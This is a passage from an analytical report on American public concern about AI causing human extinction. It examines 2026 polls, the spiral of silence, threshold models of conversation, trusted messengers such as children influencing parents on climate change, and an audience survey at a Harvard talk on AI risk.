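Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos both found 73%, but only Quinnipiac's figure is about human survival. Someone who fears mass layoffs or hacked bank accounts could easily agree with the Reuters/Ipsos statement. AP-NORC's result is just as broad, and so is Pew's earlier finding, from June, that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI (TechSpot, *Pew survey*, 2026). Neither result measures how many people expect a catastrophe. The CBS News/YouGov question comes closer because it separates AI harming people on its own from people using AI to hurt others (which worried even more respondents), but harming people could mean far less than wiping them out.

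The polls that did cover survival or extinction gave more similar results than their headlines suggest. The figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* comes from Politico, which counted everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. Only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers, close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned and the 33% who saw a high risk in the ABC poll. Roughly a third of Americans thus gave a strong answer, and including the milder answers raises the share to between 63% and 73%.

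The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since being very concerned about something is different from thinking it likely. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, made this point in 2023 about a YouGov poll in which 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Some respondents may have answered based on how likely they thought extinction was, others on how bad it would be, and others on how anxious they felt. A person who puts the chance at 2% can reasonably be very concerned. ABC's question about risk is clearer, but the poll also asked about other dangers, which may have affected the answers. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%) than of extinction.

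Time limits make a large difference too. YouGov also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time limit, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 American adults, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The two polls used slightly different answer scales, so the time limit may not account for all of the drop.

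Comparing AI with other dangers can also change people's answers. The Center for AI Safety's statement on AI described the risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that some people who rejected the statement may have objected to the comparison but still seen AI as a serious danger.

Even people who express concern to a pollster may rarely think about the subject. In the April 2023 poll, 72% said they worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war. When another survey asked Americans to name three possible causes in their own words, about 7% mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities. These figures are old, and the news has changed a lot since, but they are a reason to be careful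 with a poll that brings up the end of the world before asking whether people are concerned about it.

A person who wants to tell a relative that they are not alone in worrying can fairly say that most Americans express some concern about AI and human survival, and about a third express strong concern. Saying that three quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe would be false.

### Whether people misjudge each other's fear of AI

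Even informed campaigners can underestimate public concern about AI. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems, responded to YouGov's 46% figure with an article titled *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. The article suggested that advocates might not need to worry so much about sounding like science fiction. This is only an anecdote about one organization.

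In an April 2023 poll of the general public, Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of Americans they thought considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely. For extinction within ten years, the average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% actually held that view. The guesses were roughly right and, if anything, too high, which is the opposite of the climate findings.

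The organization had included the question partly to check whether respondents were honest. People who are embarrassed to admit a fear may still report it truthfully when they describe others, so the higher guesses could mean that more than 9% secretly held the view. Respondents may also have overestimated each other, and the poll couldn't show which explanation was right. Overestimation would fit a pattern that Gavrilets and colleagues describe from research on affirmative action, where people underestimate approval in countries where a majority approves and overestimate it where only a minority does.

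No later measurement of what people think others believe about AI catastrophe seems to exist, so the claim that Americans in 2026 suffer from pluralistic ignorance about it is a conjecture. Its best support is how quickly opinion appears to have changed. YouGov found 46% concerned in 2023 and Quinnipiac found 73% in 2026, and although the questions differed, some of that increase is probably real. If people's beliefs about others lag behind, many may still think of the fear as a fringe view. But the change happened very publicly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and it is hard to follow such news without noticing that other people are alarmed.

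Whether people underestimate or overestimate others' worry may also depend on which belief they have to guess. Suppose that Americans know little about each other's views and guess 45% on average, whatever the question. They would then underestimate the mild concern in Quinnipiac's poll (73%) by 28 points and overestimate the strong belief in ABC's (33%) by 12. A pollster could test this cheaply by asking a national sample both questions, then asking the same people to guess how everyone else had answered.

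Research on attitudes to AI in general complicates the conjecture further. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI. This made them less willing to adopt AI themselves, partly by changing how useful and how risky they thought it was. The effects were medium-sized.

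If people underestimate how much others like AI, a worried person has less reason to feel alone and may even overestimate how many people share their unease. Learning the truth could then weaken their concern, and the researchers suggest that correcting the misperception may promote acceptance of AI. Technology companies could use the method that climate campaigners recommend, but to reduce concern.

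Still, a person's attitude to using AI is weak evidence of their view on extinction risk. Many people enjoy a product and fear what its makers will do next. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 50% said it was good for them personally. People could underestimate both how much others like their chatbots and how much others fear a catastrophe. So the journal study doesn't refute the conjecture, but it does undermine the assumption that people must underestimate others' worry about AI because they underestimated others' worry about the climate.

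Other studies show no consistent direction of error either. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI writing and messaging tools more than they would themselves. Workplace leaders seem to err toward optimism. *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong* (Lovich, Meier and Taylor, 2025) reports that 76% of executives believed their employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of employees without management duties agreed.

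Mistakes about how many people worry may matter more when officials make them than when relatives do, because officials turn public concern into policy. Sparkman and colleagues mention earlier research in which many congressional staff underestimated how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their own districts. If staff also underestimate voters' fear of AI, a worried person could correct the mistake more directly by calling their representative's office than by talking to friends who already agree.

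## Why people keep quiet

In the spring of 2026, 69% of Americans said they "rarely" or "never" discussed global warming with family and friends, 27% said "occasionally" and 4% said "often", according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), George Mason University's report on its joint survey with Yale. Yet Sparkman and colleagues put the share of Americans who worry about climate change at 66%. If that share still holds, at least a third of Americans worry about the climate but rarely or never talk about it.

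Some of this silence is ordinary, because people can think about a subject alone but need someone else to discuss it with. In the autumn of 2025, 38% of Americans said they thought about global warming at least a few times a month, and 20% said they discussed it that often, according to George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025). Many people have other things to talk about. Campaigners who want people to talk about AI need to know how many would like to speak but hold back, because those people might start if something changed.

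### The spiral of silence

The best-known explanation for keeping quiet is the spiral of silence, the theory that people who feel outnumbered don't speak up, which makes their view look even rarer. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann developed it after a puzzling West German election in 1965, according to AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence*, a university summary. The two main parties were level in voting intentions, but people's expectations about which would win swung sharply.

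Noelle-Neumann (1974), in *The Spiral of Silence*, assumes that avoiding isolation matters more to most people than their own judgment. They therefore watch the people around them and the media to see how common each view is, how strongly others hold it and whether it is spreading. People speak freely if they think their side is winning and say less if they think it is losing. Others then hear the confident side more often, which makes it seem more popular, so more people on the other side fall silent.

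Suppose 60 people in a neighborhood of 100 worry about AI and 40 don't, and 30 people on each side say so. Listeners hear an even split. This disappoints some of the worried people, and 10 of them stop talking, which leaves 20 worried and 30 unworried people speaking. The majority now sounds like a minority of 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Noelle-Neumann also expects people to adapt their views to what they hear, so some may change their minds later.

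She tested the theory in the early 1970s by asking West Germans whether they would join in if other passengers on a long train journey were discussing a controversial subject. Griffin's textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence* quotes a version in which the journey lasts five hours and the subject is abortion. Across four political and moral topics, 36% of nearly 10,000 respondents were willing to talk and 51% were not. Men were more willing than women (45% against 29%), and executives and senior civil servants were more willing than farmers (47% against 19%).

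Among people who expected West Germany to become socialist, Noelle-Neumann found that 53% of those who welcomed the prospect would have discussed it on the train, compared with 28% of those who saw it as a danger, even though the second group was much larger. Interest in politics didn't explain the gap, which appeared both among people who followed politics (67% against 43%) and among those who didn't (34% against 16%). Age might explain some of it, because younger people were more willing to talk in general and she didn't compare the two camps within age groups.

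Noelle-Neumann also thought that people respond more to where opinion is heading than to where it stands. In January 1971, West Germans were about evenly divided over whether to recognize East Germany, and each camp tended to think it had the majority. But 70% of supporters expected recognition to gain ground over the next year, while only 29% of opponents expected opinion to move their way. The two states signed a treaty about two years later. She concluded that a minority that is confident of its future, and so willing to speak, will probably prevail over a majority that doubts itself.

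Two topics didn't fit the theory. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss were both minorities, but each group was at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann suggested that a long struggle may reduce a minority to a hard core who won't conform or keep quiet. People who campaign against AI extinction probably resemble that hard core. If so, the theory applies less to them than to friends who partly agree with them but say nothing.

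### How strong the effect is

Later researchers found that the effect was real but mostly small. Carroll Glynn and two colleagues pooled 17 studies that compared how much support people thought their opinion had with how willing they said they were to voice it. They found a correlation of 0.05, according to Griffin, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10.

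If half the population feels outnumbered and half is willing to speak up, a correlation of 0.05 would mean that 52.5% of people who feel supported are willing to speak up, compared with 47.5% of people who feel outnumbered. At 0.10, the figures would be 55% and 45%. These differences are far too small to silence a majority. Fuchs and colleagues (1991), in *Determinanten oeffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*, found no relationship in a survey they designed to test the theory.

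In the larger analysis, the correlation was much stronger, at 0.34, when participants talked about "obtrusive" issues with family, friends or neighbors, the people whom campaigners are told to approach. In the same illustration, 67% of those who felt supported would speak, against 33% of those who felt outnumbered. Communication researchers generally call an issue obtrusive if people meet it in their own lives, as they do rising prices, and unobtrusive if they know it only from the news. AI becomes obtrusive for someone whose cousin loses her job to it, but human extinction is outside everyone's experience, so 0.34 may be too high for talk about catastrophe. It is also the largest of several results that the researchers compared, so its size may be partly due to chance.

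Middle Tennessee State University's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence* describes a 2022 survey of about 1,500 Americans in which 45% were worried about expressing their views to their immediate family, while 62% were worried about speaking out in their community. People feel safer with their family on the whole, but whether they expect agreement affects what they say to family more than what they say to strangers, because they will have to keep seeing a relative who disapproves.

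Griffin reports a similar criticism of Noelle-Neumann, who thought the judgment of anonymous strangers made people conform. Her critics reply that family and friends exert more pressure than national opinion does, and a study of attitudes to affirmative action supports them. Online contacts seem to matter too. Pew Research Center found that people who thought their social media contacts disagreed with them about Edward Snowden's leaks on government surveillance were also less willing to discuss the subject in person.

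Noelle-Neumann assumed that fear of isolation explains silence but seldom measured that fear, and some quiet people may be shy, bored or polite. The train question is also hypothetical. Dietram Scheufele and colleagues dealt with both problems in a study of biotechnology by measuring people's fear of isolation and inviting them to a real discussion group. Griffin says that perceived opinion predicted willingness to speak much better there than in the 17 earlier studies. Even so, a correlation can't show that feeling outnumbered makes people quiet, because people who talk a lot may discover more allies.

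### Fear of looking ignorant

Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, asked what people who keep quiet are afraid of. Someone with an unpopular worry might expect that voicing it will make others dislike them as a nag or an alarmist, or think them ignorant. A gentler way to raise the subject would help with the fear of being disliked, but people who fear looking ignorant need to know more about it or feel less embarrassed about what they don't know.

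In the first of two studies, 305 students at Pennsylvania State University, none of whom doubted climate change, imagined working on a group project in the library when the conversation turned to the weather. They rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Students who thought most other students doubted climate change averaged −0.85. Those who knew that most were concerned averaged −0.23, so even they leaned toward saying nothing. Students who thought their fellow students were indifferent or polarized averaged slightly below −0.23, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

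Students who thought that others were doubters expected to seem less competent if they spoke, but not detectably less likable. The gap in reluctance between the two groups was 0.62 points. Expected competence accounted for 0.09 of that, about a seventh, so most of the reluctance must have had some other cause. Geiger and Swim's conclusion that worried people keep quiet because they expect to lose respect is therefore stronger than their results support.

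The second study was a classroom experiment. The 194 students used electronic clickers to say how concerned they were about climate change, then saw a graph that supposedly showed the whole class's answers. The researchers had actually made two graphs in advance, one showing a concerned class and the other an unconcerned one, and randomly chose which graph each session saw. The students were then told they would discuss climate change in small groups. Concerned students were more willing to take part if they believed their classmates were concerned too, and they again expected to seem more competent. This is better evidence of cause than a survey, although everyone in a session saw the same graph, so there were far fewer independent comparisons than students.

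The graph had an equally large but opposite effect on students who doubted climate change, making them less willing to talk when the class seemed concerned. A campaigner who convinces a room that everyone is worried about AI may therefore silence the skeptics without persuading them, and never hear the objections that need an answer.

The experimenter also told participants in some sessions that concern had been rising over the years, and those in others that it had been falling. This had no detectable effect on their willingness to speak, contrary to what Noelle-Neumann would have predicted.

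In the library study, students' beliefs about other students predicted whether they would speak, but their beliefs about the American public did not. Quoting a national poll about AI may therefore correct a friend's mistaken belief about the public without making them more willing to talk. The friend probably cares more about what the other people in the conversation think, which a national poll doesn't measure.

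If people keep quiet partly because they feel unqualified, practice ought to help. In *Improving Climate Change Communication*, Geiger and Swim (2017) cite earlier research on educators at places such as zoos and aquariums, who tended to avoid discussing climate change with visitors when they doubted their ability to explain it. They evaluated a training program for such places using surveys of 7,285 visitors, some of whom saw presentations given before the training and others after it. Visitors were more engaged by the later presentations. However, these speakers explained things to the public for a living and, unlike relatives at dinner, their audience had come to learn something.

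### What people fear when they bring up extinction

For AI, most of the evidence about these fears is testimony. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* (about 2023) says that people often laugh when they first hear about the subject, and that this happened even at the White House. People then hesitate to bring it up again. The page quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said it had been "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Others fear being called cultists or conspiracy theorists. PauseAI also thinks the technical difficulty of AI safety puts people off, since most of us prefer to talk about things we understand.

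PauseAI is an advocacy group with a reason to blame silence on psychology instead of on weak arguments, and its account can't show how common these fears are. But the account fits the climate research in one respect, which is that ridicule and a lack of technical knowledge can both make a person seem less sensible. That threat is probably greater with AI. People who worry about the climate can cite an overwhelming consensus among climate scientists, while people who predict extinction sound like past doomsayers who were wrong, as PauseAI acknowledges. Someone who brings it up repeatedly may also start to seem obsessed.

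People may also keep quiet because they see no point in speaking. PauseAI compares the moment when the danger sinks in to a cancer diagnosis, after which a person can feel too small to do anything about such a big problem. More confidence in conversation wouldn't help someone who feels this way, because they doubt, perhaps correctly, that speaking would make a difference (low perceived response efficacy).

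### Ten people at a table

Even a small effect of others' opinions can matter a lot in some groups. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described threshold models, in which each person joins in once a certain number of others have. Suppose Maria is at dinner with nine friends who all privately worry about AI. Each friend's threshold is the number of people who must voice the worry before that friend will. The table shows three invented versions of this dinner.

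| Dinner | Thresholds of the nine friends | Speakers if Maria stays quiet | Speakers if Maria speaks | Speakers if Maria and any one friend speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken chain | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Missing link | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Already talking | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Maria brings up AI with nine friends, each of whom will speak only after a certain number of people have. If one friend needs only one speaker, Maria's remark is enough. That makes two speakers, which is enough for the next friend, and so on until all ten have spoken. But if that first friend needs two speakers instead of one, nobody joins Maria. She would probably go home thinking that her friends don't care about AI, although all nine worry about it and the group is almost identical to the one in which everyone spoke.

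Maria can't see anyone's threshold, meaning how many others must speak up before that person will, so she can't predict whether anyone will join her. If her speaking up led all nine friends to join in, one after another, at one dinner in ten, and nobody joined in at the rest, she would add an average of 0.9 speakers per dinner. That is a good result for one remark, even though most of her attempts would fail. People who try this two or three times and give up may be judging it on too few attempts. But dinners where everyone joins in may hardly exist. Nobody seems to know how thresholds are distributed among real families and friends, and the value of speaking first depends almost entirely on that.

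To fix a missing link, Maria needs only one friend who has agreed beforehand to back her up. The psychologist Solomon Asch's studies of conformity offer some support for this. Participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth, after everyone else in the room had deliberately given the same wrong answer. Most went along with the group at least some of the time, but Griffin notes that they could withstand the pressure when just one other person gave the right answer. An ally may help less with AI risk, because Asch's participants could see the correct answer, whereas nobody can see whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

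The model leaves out some of what makes speaking first unpleasant. The first speaker takes most of the risk of ridicule, which gives everyone a reason to wait for someone else. If a friend laughs at Maria, that could also raise the others' thresholds, leaving them less willing to speak than before she said anything. The model also covers only whether people speak, not whether they change their minds. If ten people who were already worried say so, they haven't persuaded anyone, although they may now find it easier to raise the subject elsewhere or do something about it together.

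### Whether silence still describes AI

When PauseAI described the fear of ridicule, most people had only just heard the idea that AI could cause extinction. By late September 2026, most Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. That makes the subject much easier to raise, because a worried person can mention something they saw on the news without needing technical knowledge or committing to a prediction. General unease about AI is now so common and visible that a spiral of silence about it seems unlikely.

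However, only about a third of Americans see a high risk of extinction from AI, so a person who does will still be outnumbered in most groups of friends or family. Noelle-Neumann would expect them to speak up anyway if they felt that opinion was moving their way, but Geiger and Swim's experiment gives little reason to count on that. Climate change is also a discouraging precedent. It has been in the news for decades and most people worry about it, yet 69% of Americans rarely or never discuss it with people they know.

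Direct evidence on how often people discuss AI risk is harder to find than evidence on how they feel about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers how aware Americans are of AI, how often they think they interact with it and how they view its impact, none of which shows whether they talk about its dangers. The questions about catastrophe in the polls of September and October 2026 measured how afraid people were, not whether they talked about it. A pollster could measure this with a new version of the train test, asking people whether they would join in if a relative brought up human extinction from AI over dinner, and whether they thought the others at the table would agree.

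The best advice depends on what families already say about AI. If they already discuss the possibility of extinction, a person who speaks up usually adds just one more voice, so what they say matters more than whether they speak. If families talk about job losses and chatbots but avoid extinction, someone still has to raise it first, and that person would do well to bring a friend.

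## Trusted messengers, and the children who changed their parents' views

Campaigners who recommend talking to friends and family assume that people listen more readily to someone they know than to a newspaper or a stranger. The idea goes back to an American election study from 1940. Its best-known experimental support comes from North Carolina, where schoolchildren who learned about climate change changed their parents' views. There is almost no evidence about which messengers people believe on AI.

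### The two-step flow

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied how voters make up their minds during a presidential campaign. According to Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and ‘40s (A Sampling)*, their 15 local interviewers questioned 2,400 people in Erie County, Ohio, several times between May and October. Their book, *The People's Choice*, introduced the two-step flow, the theory that media messages reach many people through better-informed acquaintances. These acquaintances, known as opinion leaders, are people whom others around them consult or follow on a subject, not politicians or columnists.

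The interviewers recorded what individual voters thought at different times. The book's claim that ideas had passed from one voter to another was an inference, and Gitlin (1978) points out in *Media Sociology* that it appears only as an afterthought at the end.

Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld tried to trace how influence flowed between people in Decatur, Illinois, in the summer of 1945, and published the results in *Personal Influence* (1955). Their interviewers asked women about recent changes in their shopping, dress and opinions on public affairs, about the last film they had seen, and about who had influenced these choices. They then interviewed the people the women named. To find local experts, they asked each woman whether she knew someone who followed the news closely and could be relied on to tell her what was happening. That still describes a trusted messenger well, because it requires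 both knowledge and honesty.

The second round of interviews allowed Katz and Lazarsfeld to check whether both people remembered the advice. Gitlin reports how often the other person confirmed it:

| | Shopping | Fashion | Public affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named as having given advice, and confirmed it | 71% | 61% | 37% |
| Named as having received advice, and confirmed it | 57% | 56% | 38% |

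On public affairs, the subject closest to AI, most reports of influence were based on only one person's account. The women also remembered no personal contact behind 58% of their opinion changes on this subject. Gitlin concludes that the media may have influenced them directly, as an older theory claimed.

Gitlin was arguing that sociologists had played down the power of broadcasters. The same figures can also be read more mildly, since conversations played a part in the other 42% of changes, and people forget conversations. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz reviewed several follow-up studies and judged the theory "largely corroborated", whereas Gitlin thought most later studies had contradicted or severely qualified it. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, mention criticism that findings from one Ohio county in 1940 can't serve as universal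 laws.

Both studies also took place before most Americans had television. Joseph Klapper, a student of Lazarsfeld's, later conceded that the media are extremely effective at creating opinions on new issues, when opinion leaders have no opinion yet either. His example was Fidel Castro. Almost no Americans had heard of him a few months before he took power, and a year later most had a view of him. AI catastrophe was recently such an issue. By September 2026 most Americans had followed news about it, so a worried relative is rarely the first to tell someone about it but can still influence what they make of the news.

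### Receptive people and influential people

The two-step flow seems to imply that campaigners should find opinion leaders and convince them first. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) tested this in computer simulations of 10,000 people, each of whom influenced a few others. One person started with a new opinion, and each of the others adopted it only if a large enough share of the people who influenced them had done so. Maria's friends at dinner followed a similar rule, but each waited for a certain number of speakers rather than a percentage.

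In the main example, the average threshold was 18%. At that threshold, someone who listens to five people changes their mind after hearing from one of them, because one in five is 20%. Someone who listens to six people needs to hear from two, because one in six is only 17%. In the basic model, people who influence many others also listen to many, so the most influential people are harder to convince.

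An opinion could reach most of the population only if enough easily convinced people had contact with each other. Almost anyone could then start a cascade (a chain of people who each convince the next). Watts and Dodds counted the top 10% as influential. When people influenced three others on average, an influential person directly reached about twice as many people as an average person, but started cascades that were barely larger.

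Influential people had more of an advantage in other versions of the model. When a few people could influence as many as 119 others, influential people sometimes started cascades more than ten times the average size, though only when conditions barely allowed anything to spread. But in some close-knit networks their cascades were smaller than average, because they mostly influenced people who were also hard to convince.

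Watts and Dodds say their models are neither realistic nor exhaustive, and researchers know little about who influences whom in real life. The models also leave out influence through the media, including blogs, so they don't cover posts in which AI insiders warn the public. But the models are still a good reason not to put off a conversation until someone well connected is available. A friend who is open to the subject and likely to mention it to others may be just as useful.

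### The North Carolina experiment

In *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents*, Lawson and five colleagues (2019) tested whether children could influence their parents, even though parents usually know more. They designed a course for students aged 10 to 14 in coastal North Carolina, with a field project and four classroom activities on climate and local wildlife. Each student also interviewed a parent about changes in the weather. According to Scientific American, the questions included whether the parent believed that the sea level was rising and how that might affect local communities.

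Parents could learn from the course only through their children. The interview gave families a reason to talk, and it had the child ask questions instead of lecturing. Lawson told North Carolina Sea Grant that children share what they learn with their parents, particularly when they have tools that help them talk about it.

The researchers invited 100 randomly chosen science teachers, and 26 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 13 to teach the course and 13 to teach their usual lessons. Five teachers dropped out after they lost teaching time to Hurricane Matthew in October 2016, four of them from the group teaching the course. Students and parents answered surveys in the autumn and again in late spring, over two school years. The final sample contained 292 parents from 238 families. Of these parents, 31% were conservative, 40% moderate and 27% liberal.

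The surveys measured concern about climate change on a scale from −8 to 8. Concern rose by 2.05 points more among children who took the course than among children who didn't, and by 4.29 points more among their parents than among the other children's parents. It rose most among conservative parents, who had been the least concerned. It also rose more among fathers than mothers, and daughters influenced their parents more than sons did.

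Lawson and her colleagues think parents may accept from their own child what they would dismiss from someone else. They mention Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman who changed his views on climate change because of his son. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the parents trusted their children, and they recommend that later studies do so.

### How large the effect on parents was

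The 4.29-point difference is larger than the researchers' own statistical model implies. In that model, having a child in the course adds 1.57 points to a parent's concern, and each point by which the child's concern rises adds another 0.82. A separate model puts the course's effect on children at 1.55 points. Leaving aside some small adjustments for different kinds of families, the total effect on parents is

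1.57 + 0.82 × 1.55 ≈ 2.8 points

That would still be a large change on a 16-point range. The paper says the children's concern fully explains the effect, but more than half of it (the 1.57) is separate from any change in the child's concern. The interview may have made parents think about the subject whether or not their child was worried.

The differences between kinds of parents are much less certain than the average effect. The estimated differences in how much a child's concern influences a parent are 0.122 for conservatives (standard error 0.069), 0.108 for the parent's sex (0.101) and 0.239 for the child's sex (0.170). An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, to count as statistically significant. None of these is that large, although the paper marks all three as significant. Parents of daughters also started out less concerned than parents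 of sons, which left more room for an increase.

The claim about conservatives received a lot of attention because they are the hardest group for climate campaigners to reach. The World Economic Forum's *Children could influence their parents views on climate change* (2019) reported that concern rose by nearly 23% on average and by 28% among conservative parents. Such percentages mean little on a scale with zero in the middle, because a parent's move from −1 to 1 can't be sensibly expressed as a percentage increase.

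A further problem is that the control group's final sample included far fewer parents. The treatment group had 199 parents and 357 children, while the control group had 93 parents and 324 children, or 56 and 29 parents per 100 children. Random assignment can't correct for this, because the course may have affected which parents replied. If parents who found their child's interview interesting were more likely to complete the second survey, the course would look more persuasive than it was. The researchers found no significant difference in concern between families who answered one survey and families who answered both, but that check can't cover families who never replied.

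In the second year, every remaining teacher taught the course, including those from the original control group. That left no control group that year, so some of the comparison is probably between families surveyed in different years. The researchers adjusted for the year, but that is weaker than comparing groups surveyed at the same time.

Despite these problems, the experiment is better evidence about listeners than the Yale study, because it surveyed the parents themselves. It suggests that children can make their parents more concerned when a school gives them good material and a reason to talk. It is much weaker evidence that family members can persuade people who are politically inclined to disagree.

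### Nate Soares's audience at Harvard

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI. The nearest evidence about a messenger is the Harvard audience survey. The speaker was Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and an expert campaigner whom most listeners presumably didn't know personally. He spoke in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated. Soares and Kestin wrote up the survey together in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was helping to measure his own persuasiveness.

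Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and roughly half of them, 89 people, completed both surveys. Just over half of these respondents worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates.

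The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, so the median's jump from 50% to 70% overstates the change. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
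|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views shifted most, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to talk to relatives who have never thought about the subject. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just heard a lot of new arguments may have rated their earlier familiarity lower because they realized how little they had known. The decline among experts comes from only two people.

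Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96% agreed, a difference of two or three people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%.

This audience was unusually worried. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question gave a median of 5%, although that question didn't ask them to assume that development would go unimpeded. The Harvard survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate Soares's influence from the effect of spending an hour thinking about extinction, or from pressure to agree with the speaker, though anonymity should have reduced that pressure. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, and the talk's effect could have faded by then, as the effect of messages about the climate consensus did.

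### Who might be a trusted messenger on AI

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied who delivers a warning about AI catastrophe, such as an expert or a friend, so the case for any particular messenger is mostly guesswork. The experiment described earlier varied the text that AI experts read.

Each of the obvious messengers has a weakness. AI researchers know the most, but they disagree about the danger. Employees of AI companies know what their employers are building, but listeners may suspect them of exaggerating their products' power. People who resign to speak out no longer have that motive, and their posts can reach many strangers. Campaigners know the arguments well, but they are paid to make them. A relative usually has no money at stake and a long record the listener can judge, but no special knowledge.

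It would be cheap to test the same leaflet with different names on it, but that would measure only the effect of the names' reputations. To test the effect of a relationship, researchers could recruit pairs of relatives and teach one person in each pair a short explanation of AI risk. Either that person or an AI researcher, chosen at random, would then give the explanation to the other relative. A survey a month later would show which explainers had changed more minds and whether the listeners had told anyone else.

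### Whether trust can replace expertise

The strongest argument for relatives as messengers is that most people can't assess the technical claims and have to decide whom to believe. Someone who is honest and has nothing to gain seems a reasonable choice, though an honest person can still believe a warning that is wrong.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as his sister says. She is completely sincere but can't check what she reads. She would be this worried with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't. After hearing her, he should put the chance at

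(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 14%

Suppose a researcher would be 80% likely to give the same warning if the danger were real and 20% likely if it weren't. The same calculation gives 31%. The researcher's warning is much better evidence than the sister's, even though the man doesn't doubt her sincerity. But it has no effect on him if he never hears it or assumes it is marketing. His sister's advantage is that she can persuade him to spend an hour on the subject.

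The North Carolina course combined both kinds of trust. State climate and wildlife experts, university staff and teachers had worked together on the original material. Parents were willing to listen because of their relationship with their children, and the children could rely on the course for accurate information without being experts themselves. A person who brings up AI with friends or family after reading a few posts has the relationship but may not have reliable material.

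Trust also makes mistaken claims more persuasive. People in Watts and Dodds's simulations adopt an opinion because others have, so a false opinion would spread just as a true one does. Important qualifications can also get lost as people repeat a claim. Watts and Dodds cite a 1987 study in which 38% of recommendation chains involved at least four people, and therefore at least three retellings. If each retelling had a four in five chance of keeping a qualification (an invented figure), the qualification would survive all three only about half the time.

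The Harvard survey would be easy to distort in this way. "Half of a worried audience put the risk at 60% or more, assuming that nobody intervenes" could become "Harvard experts think there is a 70% chance that AI will kill us". A listener who looked it up would find that most of the audience were not experts, and might then dismiss the whole subject.

Relatives can also mislead without getting any fact wrong, by choosing which experts to quote. A child who passes on the consensus about climate change is repeating what nearly all climate scientists think, but someone who quotes only Soares on AI leaves out the many researchers who think the risk is far lower. The sister would do better to name the researcher whose argument convinced her, say that other researchers disagree, and offer to read both sides with her brother. He could then judge the researchers' arguments himself, so her lack of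 expertise would matter much less.

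## Deep canvassing and the guides for talking about AI

Several groups have published guides for people who want to raise AI risk with someone they know. Most of the advice is to ask questions, listen, speak personally and avoid lecturing. Political scientists have tested a similar way of talking, deep canvassing, in large randomized experiments in the United States. Those experiments show how such a conversation can work, but they were about immigrants and transgender people, so they don't show whether it works for AI.

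### How a canvasser conducts the conversation

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe a version that community groups used in 2018 to increase support for unauthorized immigrants:

1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks what the voter thinks about an immigration policy, and asks what the voter sees on each side of the issue.
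2. They talk about immigrants they have known. Canvassers who are immigrants tell their own stories.
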